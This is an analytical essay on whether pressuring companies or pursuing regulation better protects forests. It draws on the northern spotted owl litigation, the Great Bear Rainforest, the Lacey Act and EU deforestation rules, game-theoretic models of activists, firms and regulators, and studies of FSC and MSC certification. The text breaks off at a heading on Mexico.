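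Reich and Vogel also want companies to lobby for regulation. In a later interview with Capital & Main, Reich dismissed chief executives' pledges and petitions as symbolic and challenged big firms to lobby in defence of the Environmental Protection Agency. Vogel ends *The Market for Virtue* by saying that a company's responsibility includes lobbying for stricter regulation. Post (2006) objects to this in *Defining Virtue*, a review from a free-market think tank.

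### The northern spotted owl

The best American example for this view is the litigation over the northern spotted owl, which concerned the same kind of forest as the Home Depot campaign. The owl lives in the old conifer forests of Washington, Oregon and northern California, much of them on federal land. In the 1980s the Forest Service was selling large quantities of that timber to mills. Members of Congress from timber states defended the sales, so environmental groups went to court, relying mainly on wildlife and forest statutes from the 1970s.

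In June 1990, after a judge had rejected its reasons for an earlier refusal, the US Fish and Wildlife Service listed the northern spotted owl as threatened under the Endangered Species Act. In May 1991 William Dwyer, a federal judge in Seattle, ruled for the Seattle Audubon Society and other groups and barred the Forest Service from selling timber in the owl's habitat until it adopted a lawful plan to protect the bird. Dwyer found that the agencies had deliberately and systematically refused to obey the wildlife laws, and he blamed senior officials in the executive branch, not the agencies' scientists and rangers. This looks a lot like regulatory capture, and ending it required a court ruling.

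The Clinton administration produced the Northwest Forest Plan in 1994. It covers 24.5 million acres, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *Northwest Forest Plan & Amendment*. The plan put much of the old forest into reserves, protected strips of land along streams, required surveys for rare species before logging, and left other areas open to timber sales. Logging on federal land in the region fell to a small fraction of its 1980s level, although some of it moved elsewhere.

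Small towns that depended on federal timber suffered heavily. Mills closed, and counties lost revenue from timber sales that had helped to pay for roads and schools. People still argue about how many jobs were lost to protecting the owl, because automation had been reducing mill work for years. OPB (2025), Oregon's public broadcaster, describes the owl itself as already on the brink of extinction, and part of the reason is competition from the barred owl, which limits on logging cannot prevent.

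### The plan in 2026

The 1994 plan still governs the region's national forests, but the Forest Service is rewriting it. The agency gave notice of an amendment in December 2023 and published a draft in November 2024, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *Northwest Forest Plan Amendment*. It restarted the process under the Trump administration. In an announcement reproduced in Bagett (2026), the agency promises to "increase sustainable timber outputs" and to refine the survey requirements. The Oregon Board of Forestry (2026) expects the amendment to reduce those requirements and to redefine the reserves around older trees, which could open younger mature forest to logging. The Forest Service plans a final decision in early 2028.

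Other federal protections are under pressure too. The Bureau of Land Management is revising its plans for 2.5 million acres of western Oregon, and its acting director wants to return timber production to "historic levels", according to KYKN's *BLM Launches Public Comment on Western Oregon Timber Plan* (2026). In August the administration moved to open millions of acres of untouched national forest to commercial use by ending the "roadless rule", according to Mann's *Trump administration moves to open untouched national forests to logging* (2026).

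Campaigners can still go to court, and sometimes they win, whereas those who won Home Depot's promise in 1999 had no comparable way to enforce it. In October 2026 the Bureau and several timber groups dropped their challenge to a ruling that had halted a logging project in Oregon (Blow, 2026, *BLM drops appeal of ruling that found logging project risked 'ecological disruption'*). The Center for Biological Diversity also filed two suits over logging in Washington's Methow Valley. *Lawsuit Challenges Massive Washington Logging Project That Would Harm Old-Growth Forests* (2026) announces the first, filed in August over plans to clear old growth that the Northwest Forest Plan protects. *Lawsuit Challenges Washington Logging Project Threatening Old-Growth, Northern Spotted Owls* (2026) announces the second, filed in December, and alleges that federal agencies approved a project on the basis of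 specific safeguards and then let the logging go ahead without them. Both announcements give only the plaintiff's side, and the courts have yet to decide either case.

### What a pledge could have reached

Private rules cover a larger area. The Northwest Forest Plan covers about 10 million hectares. The FSC had certified more than twice as much by 2001 and about sixteen times as much by 2012, in dozens of countries where American judges have no power. A retailer's pledge can also cover wood from other countries.

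But a hectare under the FSC isn't equivalent to a hectare in one of the plan's reserves, because most certified forests are still managed for timber. Much of the early growth in certification was also in Sweden, Poland and the United States, where managers were already fairly close to the standard. Dwyer's injunction, by contrast, stopped sales that the government was trying to make, and it affected every mill at once, including those that didn't care about their reputation. Even Boise Cascade, which was able to ignore protests for years after retailers had given in, couldn't buy the federal timber that the injunction had taken off the market.

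Whether pressing companies or pressing governments is faster depends on whether one counts the time to win a commitment or the time for it to take effect. Home Depot made its promise ten months after the nationwide protests began, but then missed its own deadline. The owl's defenders spent years in litigation before they won anything on that scale, but the injunction took effect without thousands of suppliers first having to find out where their wood came from.

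The owl case probably makes the legal route look easier than it usually is. The government owned the trees, so it could end the logging by not selling them. Strict statutes already existed and allowed private groups to sue, and the judge was independent enough to rule against the administration. Campaigners trying to protect a forest in Borneo have had few of these advantages.

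## The case for using company pressure to win law

The groups that defended the northern spotted owl could go to court because Congress had passed strict wildlife laws in the 1970s. Campaigners without such a law have to get one passed, usually while the companies it would affect lobby against it. A third view is that campaigners can weaken this opposition by pressing some of those companies first. On this view, a company's pledge is mainly a step towards a statute, so it matters less if the pledge doesn't cover the companies that lag behind or doesn't last. Company rules and public regulation can also work side by side, as soy buyers' rules and Brazil's land registry seem to have done.

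### How pressure can change a company's lobbying

In *Linking Public and Private Politics* (2013), the economists Thomas Lyon and Stephen Salant turned Vogel's point about rivals' costs into a formal model of activist strategy. As Egorov and Harstad summarise it, activists force individual firms to regulate themselves in order to change how those firms lobby later. A firm that has had to cut its emissions wants other firms to cut theirs too, so it supports a law instead of opposing it.

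A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose that two sawmills, A and B, sell to the same buyers. A load of timber costs $10 to produce, or $22 if the mill spares old trees. The price starts at $100 a load and falls by $1 for every load the two mills sell between them, and each mill chooses the output that earns it the most, given what the other sells. Their profits are then:

| | Mill A | Mill B |
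|---|---|---|
| Neither mill spares old trees | $900 | $900 |
| A campaign makes only A spare them | $484 | $1,156 |
| A law makes both spare them | $676 | $676 |

At first, a law would cost each mill $224, so both lobby against it. Once campaigners have forced A to spare old trees, a law would earn A an extra $192 by raising B's costs and the price of timber, so A has a reason to lobby for it.

But B will probably lobby harder against the law, because it took business from A when the campaign began and a law would now cost it $480, more than twice as much as before. A would also still prefer no rules at all. If it can quietly drop its pledge, it will earn more that way than by helping to pass a law, so campaigners have to hold it to the pledge until the law passes.

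Lyon notes in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that firms seeking protection from competition normally use the state to raise their rivals' costs and have no need to raise their own first, which is why the strategy needs activists. But some firms come to support strict rules without activist pressure. Grey (2017), in *Corporate Lobbying for Environmental Protection*, models a polluting firm that invests in clean technology and then lobbies for strict rules to take market share from its rivals. Grey's examples include DuPont, the leading ozone polluter of the 1980s, which lobbied for a complete ban on its own product. *Enemy of My Enemy* also examines how firms that can adapt to climate rules more cheaply than their competitors try to influence policy. A company's support for a law therefore doesn't by itself show that a campaign changed the company's position.

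A campaign can also lead to a law when the company refuses to change. Egorov and Harstad give the example of Nestlé, which activists boycotted in the 1980s and 1990s for marketing infant formula to mothers. The company took no credible voluntary action, but governments intervened, and in 2003 India effectively banned its promotion of breast-milk substitutes. The ban came so long after the boycott began that other causes may have contributed.

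There is some evidence that the two kinds of pressure weaken each other's effects. *Organizational Responses to Public and Private Politics* (Hiatt and colleagues, 2015) studied American petroleum companies from 1982 to 2010. When climate activists testified at congressional hearings, the companies tended to adopt new practices internally. When activists protested against the companies, they mostly changed how they presented themselves to outsiders. The more a company faced one kind of pressure, the less it responded to the other. This suggests that campaigners can't simply add the effects together, though it doesn't refute Lyon and Salant, whose model concerns lobbying. Surveys also suggest that voluntary programmes can weaken public support for law.

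### The Great Bear Rainforest

The best example supporting this view is probably the Great Bear Rainforest. Lowe's banned its wood in 2000. According to the Government of British Columbia, the forest covers 6.4 million hectares of the province's coast, an area the size of Ireland, and is home to 26 of the indigenous peoples known in Canada as First Nations.

First Nations and environmental groups were in conflict with logging companies in the Great Bear Rainforest for much of the 1980s and 1990s. Mongabay's *The inside story of how Great Bear Rainforest went from a war* (2016) describes how protests over Clayoquot Sound, further south, grew into a movement to save the forests of the central and north coast, which environmentalists named the Great Bear Rainforest in 1997. Protesters organized blockades and boycotts, and police made hundreds of arrests.

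Campaigners also went after the companies' customers abroad. The National Observer's *From conflict to collaboration* (2016) reports that Greenpeace activists cut up trees with chainsaws outside the German Pulp and Paper Association's office in Bonn. The campaign's targets included German publishers, Staples and Ikea. According to the University of British Columbia's UBC Wiki, several customers cancelled many of their contracts with the logging companies.

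The logging companies then began to negotiate. They and the environmental groups worked through the Joint Solutions Project, while First Nations and the province held separate government-to-government talks. An account on the Coast Funds website (2016) treats the customers as participants too. But First Nations and the province, not the companies and campaigners, had the power to decide how the land was used, and they announced the main decisions in 2006.

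It took another ten years to put those decisions fully into effect. The big consumer brands met in 2008 and again in 2013 to hear about progress by First Nations, the government and the industry. Kristi Chester Vance of the campaign group ForestEthics told Mongabay that these meetings were critical in forcing the industry and government to meet their deadlines. Vance said the customers were ready to buy, but only once someone could confirm that the logging was ethical. The March 2014 deadline for full implementation still passed without an announcement.

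First Nations and the province signed the final agreement on February 1, 2016, according to Indigenous Watchdog. The province issued a land use order that month, and British Columbia's *Great Bear Rainforest (Forest Management) Act* (2016) received assent on May 19. The order and the Act are together meant to conserve 85 percent of the forest and 70 percent of the old growth over time. When the Act came into force on January 1, 2017, the province limited logging to 2.5 million cubic metres a year through 2026. Greenpeace said logging had fallen by around 40 percent since its campaign began.

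The pressure on customers almost certainly helped bring this about. The companies negotiated after losing contracts, and buyers were still asking for progress reports seven years after the first land-use decisions. It is harder to say how much the pressure helped, because Vance and others who stress the customers' role ran the campaigns that recruited those customers. First Nations, without whom no agreement could have gone ahead, had also been contesting the logging before most of those customers took an interest.

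The case also differs from Lyon and Salant's model because the logging companies seem to have wanted a law more to sell their wood again than to burden their rivals. A legally binding settlement could reassure buyers in a way the companies' own promises could not. The province could also set a limit for each logging licence, so the law covered every company in the forest, whether or not its customers cared.

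### The American ban on illegal timber

In 2008 Congress amended the Lacey Act, which regulates trade in wildlife and plants, to make it a crime to trade in wood logged in violation of the source country's laws. According to BuildingGreen, importers had to declare the species and country of origin, and federal authorities could seize illegal timber even from someone who did not know it was illegal. The United States was the first country with such a ban, according to WWF's *Joint recommendations to halt the illegal timber trade*.

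Greenpeace, the Sierra Club, Defenders of Wildlife and organised labour supported the amendments, as did the American Forest & Paper Association, the trade body behind the SFI certification scheme. Donna Harman, the association's president, said illegal logging cost the industry about $460 million a year in lost exports and that the law would "level the playing field", according to Agriculture XPRT's *Environmental & industry groups commend new US ban on illegal wood imports*. Lynn Scarlett, a former deputy secretary of the interior, described the amendments as a bipartisan effort by a Democratic Congress and President Bush, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Lacey Act*.

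American producers behaved much like mill A, supporting a law that would raise foreign competitors' costs. But there is little sign that campaigners had put them in that position. They already had to obey American law while competing with loggers who ignored the law in their own countries. The Congressional Research Service's *The Lacey Act* (2012) lists protecting American timber jobs and prices as one reason for the amendments, alongside conservation abroad. The campaigns against retailers such as Home Depot probably made illegal logging better known, and some of the same groups joined the coalition for the law, but the industry would have had a good reason to support it without those campaigns.

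The industry's interests may also explain why the law covers much less than the protesters asked for. It bans only illegal wood, so a company can still import cedar from an old-growth forest if the logger obeys local law. Campaigners who need companies' support for a law may have to accept the version that suits those companies.

That support lasted, though. After federal agents searched Gibson Guitar in Nashville over wood from India, members of Congress introduced a bill in October 2011 to amend the Act. A coalition of wood industry and environmental groups publicly defended the Act, according to Woodworking Network's *Lacey Act*, and the bill did not become law. The government later returned the Indian wood and agreed that the relevant Indian law was unclear. Gibson admitted that it had kept importing ebony from Madagascar after learning that this was illegal, according to a later edition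 of the Congressional Research Service report.

### Europe's timber and deforestation laws

The EU Timber Regulation of 2010 also bans illegally logged wood. Its most direct cause seems to have been the American law. *The United States' Lacey Act*, a profile on a website about model laws, states that the 2008 amendments motivated the European regulation and partly served as its model, and that Australia copied them too. If the market campaigns contributed, they did so indirectly, through the American law. But this shows that a law won in one large market can spread to others. The American and European laws also hold foreign loggers to their own countries' rules, which makes them easier to defend against a trade complaint than the Austrian import restrictions of 1992.

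The EU Deforestation Regulation, adopted in 2023, is much stricter. It covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber and soy as well as wood, and it bars products from land deforested since the end of 2020, even if the clearing was legal. Companies have to trace their goods to the plot of land they came from.

The old-growth campaigns came long before this law but are unlikely to have been its main cause. They were about logging ancient forests, whereas the law is largely about clearing forests for farmland. The EU also had its own reason to act, because its consumers are a major source of demand for the crops and cattle that replace tropical forest (Zantow 2026, *How the EU Deforestation Policy Could Reduce Forest Loss Around the World*).

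As of early December 2026, the EU deforestation regulation is due to take effect on December 30, according to Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026). The EU had planned to start at the end of 2024 but delayed twice, by a year each time. The rules will affect producers far from any campaign. Australian exporters have been attending a webinar on how to comply, and Condon (2026) reports in *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone* that the webinar appeared to remove any doubt about the start.

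Each postponement leaves companies that prepared early in mill A's position, paying for something their rivals can still avoid. Lyon and Salant's model implies that these companies should lobby for the law to start on time, and there are signs that some want this. The World Resources Institute and the Institute for European Environmental Policy (IEEP), two research organisations, planned a September event in Brussels around the message that business was ready, according to IEEP's *Ready for the EUDR* (2026). That message came from the organisers, though, and the two postponements suggest that companies and governments wanting more time have so far had more influence.

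## What a formal model predicts when activists, firms and regulators interact

Lyon and Salant's model starts after activists have forced a firm to change, so it doesn't explain why the firm gave in or whether it would have done better to hold out and see what the government did. Egorov and Harstad modeled that earlier stage, with an activist, a firm and a regulator each choosing when to act. They circulated a first version in 2015 and published the model in 2017. They found that private politics helps activists and hurts firms when no regulator is ready to act, but hurts activists and helps firms when one is.

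### The players and their payoffs

In the model, a firm is doing something harmful. It can stop voluntarily, or a regulator can make it stop. The activist can't impose a rule but can organise a boycott. Anyone can act at any moment. Leaving boycotts aside for now, these are the yearly payoffs:

| | Firm | Regulator | Activist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The firm regulates itself | −*c* | *s* | *b* |
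| The regulator imposes a rule | −(*c* + *k*) | *s* − *q* | *b* |

Here *c* is the firm's cost of complying, and *k* is the extra cost of paperwork when the state is in charge. The regulator values the change at *s* but spends *q* on monitoring if it imposes the rule. The activist gains *b* either way. The discount rate, *r*, measures how much less people value money for each year they have to wait for it. If *r* is 5 percent, $1 million a year forever is worth $20 million today.

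The firm and the regulator both prefer a pledge to a law, because a pledge saves them *k* and *q*. But the firm would most like to leave things as they are, which is the outcome the regulator likes least.

### Why the firm and the regulator both stall

Suppose first that there is no activist. The firm can't be sure to pledge immediately, even though a pledge would avoid the red tape. If the regulator expected an immediate pledge, it would hold off to save *q*, and a firm that expects the regulator to hold off has no reason to pledge. The regulator can't be sure to act either, because the firm would then pledge just beforehand, and the regulator would have done better to wait.

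Game theorists handle this kind of problem with a mixed strategy, in which each side acts at a random time, with a fixed chance per year. Each side's chance has to leave the other exactly undecided between acting and waiting, since otherwise the other would simply do whichever it preferred. In Egorov and Harstad's solution, the firm makes a pledge at rate φ and the regulator acts at rate γ:

φ = *r*(*s* − *q*)/*q*

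γ = *rc*/*k*

To illustrate with invented numbers, let *r* be 0.05 and, in millions of dollars a year, let *c* be 4, *k* be 1, *s* be 3 and *q* be 1. The firm saves $4 million in compliance costs by waiting a year, but it risks paying $1 million a year in red tape forever, which is equivalent to paying $20 million today. The saving equals the expected cost if the regulator's chance of acting is 0.20 a year, because a fifth of $20 million is $4 million. The regulator loses a net benefit of $2 million by waiting a year, but it may get a pledge that saves it $20 million in monitoring. The loss equals the expected saving if the firm's chance of making a pledge is 0.10 a year.

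The combined rate is 0.30 a year, so the expected wait is 3.3 years. The regulator is twice as likely as the firm to act first, so the final rule is public with probability 2/3. The table shows what happens when one of the costs changes.

| | φ | γ | Expected wait | Chance that the rule is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.10 | 0.20 | 3.3 years | 2/3 |
| Complying costs $1 million (*c* = 1) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 6.7 years | 1/3 |
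| Monitoring costs $2 million (*q* = 2) | 0.025 | 0.20 | 4.4 years | 8/9 |

Oddly, the wait is twice as long when complying is cheap. A firm that can comply cheaply needs only a slight threat of regulation to consider a pledge, so the regulator acts less often in the model's solution. The regulator is also more likely to end up monitoring the firm when monitoring is expensive. Egorov and Harstad call that result "perverse" and explain that the firm takes advantage of the regulator's reluctance.

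These details deserve little weight because they depend on each side keeping the other undecided, which no official or manager sets out to do. The explanation for the delay, that a firm can stall if the regulator prefers a pledge to a law, is more believable.

### What a boycott can do without a regulator

Now suppose there is an activist but no regulator willing to act. During a boycott, the activist spends money on publicity and events, its supporters go without the product, and the firm loses sales. Egorov and Harstad assume that an endless boycott would cost the firm more than complying, since otherwise the firm could ignore it. The result is a war of attrition, in which both sides take losses for as long as the boycott lasts and each hopes the other will give up first.

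Rainforest Action Network's campaign against Citigroup from 2000 to 2004 was a contest of this kind. It targeted the bank's loans to companies involved in unsustainable mining and logging. Students at Columbia University cut up their Citibank cards, and protesters picketed the homes of senior executives. According to Egorov and Harstad, the campaigners were almost ready to give up when Citigroup's dealings with the energy company Enron damaged its reputation. This gave the bank more reason to repair its name, and the campaign succeeded.

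The 2015 version of the model predicts that a boycott is more likely to succeed if it costs the activist a lot and the firm little, because an activist will keep paying for an expensive boycott only if the firm is likely to give in soon. A 2018 article about the published paper, *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive*, predicts the opposite. In a competitive industry, customers can easily switch to a similar product, so a boycott is cheap to organise. The firm has thin margins and may never win those customers back. Egorov and Harstad therefore expect boycotts to be more common and more successful in such industries, with some firms giving in before a boycott starts.

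The later prediction is much easier to believe, and it fits Baron's advice to target companies whose customers can easily switch. But such a complete change suggests that the prediction depends heavily on how one models the contest. King's finding that the typical boycott has little effect on revenue is also a problem for the prediction, because firms may be giving in to protect their reputations, regardless of how much competition they face.

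Egorov and Harstad's activist always wants the same thing, whereas the activist in Baron and Diermeier's *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (2007) chooses what to demand, what reward to promise and what harm to threaten. The firm agrees if the reward and the avoided harm are together worth at least the profit it would lose by complying. For example, if complying would cost a retailer $8 million and the protests would cost it $5 million, the activist must also offer a reward worth at least $3 million, perhaps favourable publicity.

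In this model, activists demand more from firms that they expect to give in, and also from firms whose practices are already better. This gives firms a reason to seem unwilling to give in. A firm that improves its practices early also risks activists treating the improvement as a starting point for further demands, which Baron and Diermeier call a hold-up problem. The firm will act early only if it trusts the activists to leave it alone afterwards, or expects them to move on to another target. Home Depot may have faced this problem, since environmental groups were still campaigning against it more than twenty years after its 1999 promise.

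### How a regulator reverses the result

The reversal concerns firms' ability to make believable pledges. Without a regulator, boycotting a firm that couldn't make such a pledge would achieve nothing, because the firm would have nothing to offer the boycotter. The ability to make one therefore exposes the firm to pressure, which hurts the firm and helps the activist.

If a regulator is ready to act and the firm can't make a believable pledge, the regulator imposes a rule immediately because it has nothing to wait for. The activist gets everything it wants without a campaign. If the firm can make such a pledge, the regulator waits for one and the firm stalls. In the example above, the firm's expected cost falls from the equivalent of $5 million a year to $4 million, while the delay deprives the activist of a seventh of the rule's value. If complying costs only $1 million, the activist loses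 a quarter of it. The regulator gains nothing on average, because the delay cancels out what it hopes to save on monitoring.

Boycotts also serve a different purpose when all three players are involved. In the main solution of the 2015 version, a boycott makes the regulator more likely to act but doesn't make the firm any more likely to regulate itself. Egorov and Harstad's example is the infant-formula boycott of Nestlé, where governments acted but the company did not.

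To extend the invented example, suppose a boycott costs the activist twice *b* to start and a tenth of *b* a year to run. The regulator then acts at a rate of about 0.06 a year before the boycott, 0.24 during it and 0.20 if it fails. The rate is low beforehand because the firm already fears a boycott, so a smaller threat from the regulator is enough to keep the firm undecided. This leaves the activist worse off than if it couldn't boycott at all, by exactly the cost of starting one.

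This result depends on which solution of the model one picks. In another solution, the firm gives in as soon as a boycott begins. In a third, the regulator does nothing during the boycott and the firm gives in faster. Egorov and Harstad concentrate on the solution in which any of the three might act, which they argue is the relevant one for studying boycotts. Even there, the regulator doesn't care about the boycott, and acts more often only because the activist would otherwise have no reason to continue. In practice, a boycott probably influences officials by changing what voters think, which the model leaves out.

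### The United States and Europe

Egorov and Harstad think their model can explain why activism and self-regulation are more common in the United States and public regulation is more common in Europe. They argue that American firms usually face more competition because their home market is large, whereas differences in law, language and taste still divide Europe into smaller markets. A boycott should therefore be easier to organise in the United States and harm its target more.

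The American airline industry is an exception that supports this. Four carriers dominate it, while Europe has many low-cost airlines. As the model predicts, Americans seldom boycott airlines, and calls to do so rarely have any effect, even after a scandal such as the one in 2017, when a passenger was dragged off a United flight.

The airlines are a good example, but the overall evidence is weak. The published paper shows that the model fits a known pattern, which is easier than predicting one nobody had noticed. Gridlock in Congress gave American campaigners another reason to press companies. And the boycott of Shell, which Egorov and Harstad call perhaps the most famous, was most effective in Germany.

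Their comparison of Shell with Nestlé has a similar weakness. They attribute the different outcomes to competition, since petrol is much the same everywhere while Nestlé had a dominant position in food and drink. But Shell had to change its plan for only one platform, whereas Nestlé would have had to change its marketing in many countries. Comparing many industries within one country would be a better test.

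### How far the assumptions hold

The reversal occurs only if the regulator wants the rule enough to pay for enforcing it (*s* > *q*). Many governments don't want it that much. The British government sided with Shell over the Brent Spar, and the captured agencies that Daubanes and Rochet describe would also hold back. If officials would never act on their own, private politics should help activists, even in a country whose regulators have ample legal powers. This was probably the situation in most of the successful company campaigns described so far.

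Another assumption is that a pledge is permanent and achieves as much as a law. But Home Depot missed its deadline, and companies sometimes abandon their pledges. Suppose in the original example a pledge achieves only 60 percent of the benefit, or $1.8 million a year, and the regulator can still act after the firm makes it. A law is worth more to the regulator, at $2 million a year after monitoring costs, so the regulator will impose it at once instead of waiting for the pledge. A weak pledge therefore doesn't delay the law, as long as the regulator knows the pledge is weak.

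Egorov and Harstad assume that everyone knows all the costs and benefits. Greenpeace's mistake about the oil on the Brent Spar shows how badly that assumption can fail. For activists, the worst case is probably a weak pledge that officials mistake for a strong one, because it delays the law and achieves little itself.

Laws can also achieve less than the activist's full *b*. In 2010 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors barred restaurants from giving away toys with children's meals that failed nutritional limits. McDonald's got around the rule by charging ten cents for the toy. The model treats laws and pledges as equally good and equally complete, but whether the activist loses more from a weak law or a weak pledge depends on the case. An activist who expects a law to be stricter or last longer has more to lose when a pledge replaces it.

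The model also has only one firm, so it leaves out laggards and the kind of lobbying Lyon and Salant describe. Egorov and Harstad acknowledge that future work should include competing firms and lobbying.

Adding more firms to the model could strengthen the case for either private campaigning or regulation. In Baron and Diermeier's model, several potential targets may compete to improve their practices, each hoping that the activist will choose another firm. This competition can improve a whole industry more than a campaign against a single firm would. Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, also model more than one firm, with a confrontational activist and a cooperative one facing a firm that regulates itself and another that only maximises profit. But none of this changes the behaviour of a firm that ignores protests, as Boise Cascade did, so there is still a case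 for a law.

### When self-regulation forestalls a law

Egorov and Harstad conclude that firms' ability to regulate themselves hurts activists when a regulator is ready to act. In an older model, from Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the public can gain even when firms regulate themselves specifically to prevent a law. The model assumes that consumers who want stricter pollution rules have to organise and lobby for them, which is expensive. Firms first cut pollution voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to lobby for further cuts, and if they do, the firms lobby against them.

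Whether firms cut pollution voluntarily depends on how hard it is for consumers to organise. If it is very hard, firms have no need to act. If it is very easy, the cuts needed to stop consumers from lobbying would cost firms more than they are worth. Firms regulate themselves when the difficulty is between these extremes. Maxwell and colleagues quote an appliance industry official who said that the only way to avoid regulation was to "move faster than the government".

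A made-up example shows why consumers can still benefit. Suppose that lobbying costs consumers $10 million and wins them a law worth $30 million, a net gain of $20 million. To prevent the lobbying, firms have to offer a voluntary cut worth more than $20 million, because lawmakers would add to any cut the firms had already made. If every $5 million of voluntary cuts raises the final outcome of lobbying by $1 million, the firms have to offer $25 million. Lobbying would then get consumers $35 million, less $10 million in costs, which is no better than the $25 million they get without lobbying. They end up $5 million better off than if the firms had made no voluntary cut, although pollution falls by less than it would have under the original law.

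The result holds only under certain conditions. One is that lobbying by one side doesn't much change how effective the other side's lobbying is. The result also counts only the effects on the firms and consumers in the model. Maxwell and colleagues find that lobbying already produces weaker rules than would be best for society, and that self-regulation may make the shortfall worse. Someone who cares mainly about the environment, and not about what campaigners save on lobbying, may reasonably prefer that campaigners fight for regulation.

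The two models disagree largely because they make different assumptions about whether getting a law requires lobbying. In Egorov and Harstad's model, the regulator would act without it, so a voluntary cut that prevents regulation deprives activists of a rule they would have got anyway. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, the alternative to a voluntary cut is an expensive political fight. A campaign group should therefore worry more about a company's pledge when officials are already preparing a rule than when a rule would take years of lobbying.

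Maxwell and colleagues also have some evidence that firms respond to the threat of regulation. American emissions of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, even though they were unregulated. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had lower emissions, even after a correction for the possibility that pollution drives people to join. But conservation groups can also protest directly against a factory, so their membership is an imperfect measure of the threat of regulation. Federal law had required public disclosure of toxic emissions since 1987, and campaigners could use the disclosures against companies as well as in politics.

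The model also assumes that people correctly judge when a voluntary cut makes lobbying unnecessary. The experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* suggest that even fairly modest programmes can put people off seeking stricter rules.

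## Whether forest and fisheries labels change what producers do

Egorov and Harstad assume in their model that a company's pledge achieves as much as a law. Labels are a good way to test this because auditors inspect certified forests and fisheries every year, and researchers can compare them with uncertified ones. The FSC label seems to have slowed forest clearing in Chile and perhaps in Indonesia, but the best study of Mexico found no effect. Researchers know less about fisheries, but a long dispute over mackerel shows how much a label can depend on governments.

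### How a producer earns a label

The FSC began in 1993, after the failed forest talks in Rio, and the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) followed in 1997. *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (Christian, Ainley and colleagues, 2013) describes the MSC as a joint project of WWF and Unilever, then one of the world's largest seafood processors. Unilever had a practical reason to take part, since it wanted to buy all its fish from sustainable sources by 2005.

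Both councils write standards and leave the inspections to independent auditing firms. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015) explain how this works for forests in *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* The FSC's ten principles include obeying the law, respecting indigenous people's rights and looking after forests of high conservation value. A forest owner hires an accredited auditor to check whether the forest meets them. If the auditor finds a problem, it issues a corrective action request, which lists what the owner must change to get or keep the certificate. A certificate lasts five years, with annual inspections, and an owner who is slow to fix problems can lose it.

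Companies that process or trade wood from a certified forest need their own chain-of-custody certificates, which let buyers trace labelled wood back to the forest. If any company in the chain has no certificate, the wood can't carry the label. This may help explain why Home Depot sells so much unlabelled wood from FSC forests.

It is unclear how much auditors ask of forest owners. One study that Blackman and colleagues cite found that most of more than 1,000 corrective requests to 35 Mexican forest operations concerned minor procedural matters. Another, of 129 operations in 21 countries, found that most requests called for real changes on the ground.

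Under the MSC's system, auditors score a fishery out of 100 on many indicators, grouped under three principles: the health of the fish stock, the effect on the ecosystem, and management. The fishery needs at least 60 on every indicator and an average of at least 80 for each principle. If an indicator scores between 60 and 80, the auditor sets a condition that the fishery has up to five years to meet. For example, a fishery that scored 95, 85 and 62 on three indicators would average just over 80 and could use the label immediately, although its third score barely passed.

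Fisheries choose their auditors and pay for the work, typically between $15,000 and $120,000. An auditor that approves a fishery can also expect to earn more from the annual checks, so it has a reason to score fisheries generously. The MSC doesn't receive the audit fees, but it charges companies to use its logo, based on how much seafood they sell. Those charges grew from 7 percent of its budget in 2006 to 49 percent in 2011. In 2006 Walmart promised to buy all its wild-caught fish from MSC fisheries within five years, which put pressure on the MSC to certify big fisheries quickly. *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis* (2010) called for the MSC to change its process so that it had no financial incentive to certify large fisheries.

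By December 2012 the MSC had certified 183 fisheries. The 141 with available data landed just under 7 million tonnes a year, or about 7 percent of the world's reported catch. The FSC had certified more than 28 million hectares in 53 developing countries by 2014.

### The industry's own labels

Forest companies backed several labels as alternatives to the FSC, including the American timber industry's SFI and Chile's CERTFOR. Chile's main forestry trade association developed CERTFOR with several quasi-governmental agencies in response to American retailers' demands for sustainable wood (Heilmayr and Lambin, 2016, *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests*). The Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), an international body that approves national schemes, later endorsed it.

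Chile's main environmental problem was that companies were clearing natural forest to plant pine and eucalyptus. Early outside assessments found that CERTFOR did little to protect natural forest, but its final standard for plantations clearly limited this clearing. Heilmayr and Lambin think competition from the FSC may explain the change. The FSC's rules were still stricter because they also restricted certification of plantations that had already replaced natural forest.

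CERTFOR didn't satisfy campaigners, who had been shut out of writing it. The two largest forestry companies, Arauco and CMPC, had supported it as an alternative to the FSC, but after campaign groups kept criticising it, both sought FSC certification as well. CERTFOR also became stricter. Campaigners who regarded SFI as worthless would probably have predicted a worse outcome, though a stricter rule doesn't guarantee that companies clear less forest.

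### Why certified producers look better than they are

The easiest way to judge a label, comparing certified producers with everyone else, usually overstates the label's effect because of selection bias. A well-run forest can pass an audit without changing much, so its owner has more reason to apply than the owner of a badly run one. In Mexico, the groups that introduced FSC certification deliberately started with forests that were already well managed.

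Researchers try to correct for selection bias by matching each certified forest with uncertified ones that resemble it in size, altitude, distance from cities and so on. They then compare how much each group changed after certification, a method called difference-in-differences. Some invented figures show how much this can matter:

| Forest lost per year | Before certification | After certification |
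|---|---|---|
| Certified forests | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Similar uncertified forests | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| All uncertified forests | 3.0% | 2.9% |

The label can account for only a 0.1-point reduction in the percentage of forest lost each year. Annual losses fell by 0.2 points in certified forests, but they also fell by 0.1 points in similar forests without the label. Comparing the two groups only after certification, when uncertified forests lost 2.9 percent a year and certified forests lost 1.0 percent, would put the label's effect at 1.9 points. That is too high because the certified forests were already losing much less before they were certified.

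Even this method can go wrong, for example when a forest gets a new manager who both applies for certification and stops illegal clearing. The label will then get credit for the manager's work. As Romero, Sills and colleagues argue, nobody can attribute a result to the FSC without first ruling out rival explanations. Few studies have seriously tried to do this. In 2015 Blackman and colleagues knew of only six quantitative studies of forest certification that tried to correct for selection bias, and only one of those used data from both before and after certification.

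### Mexico

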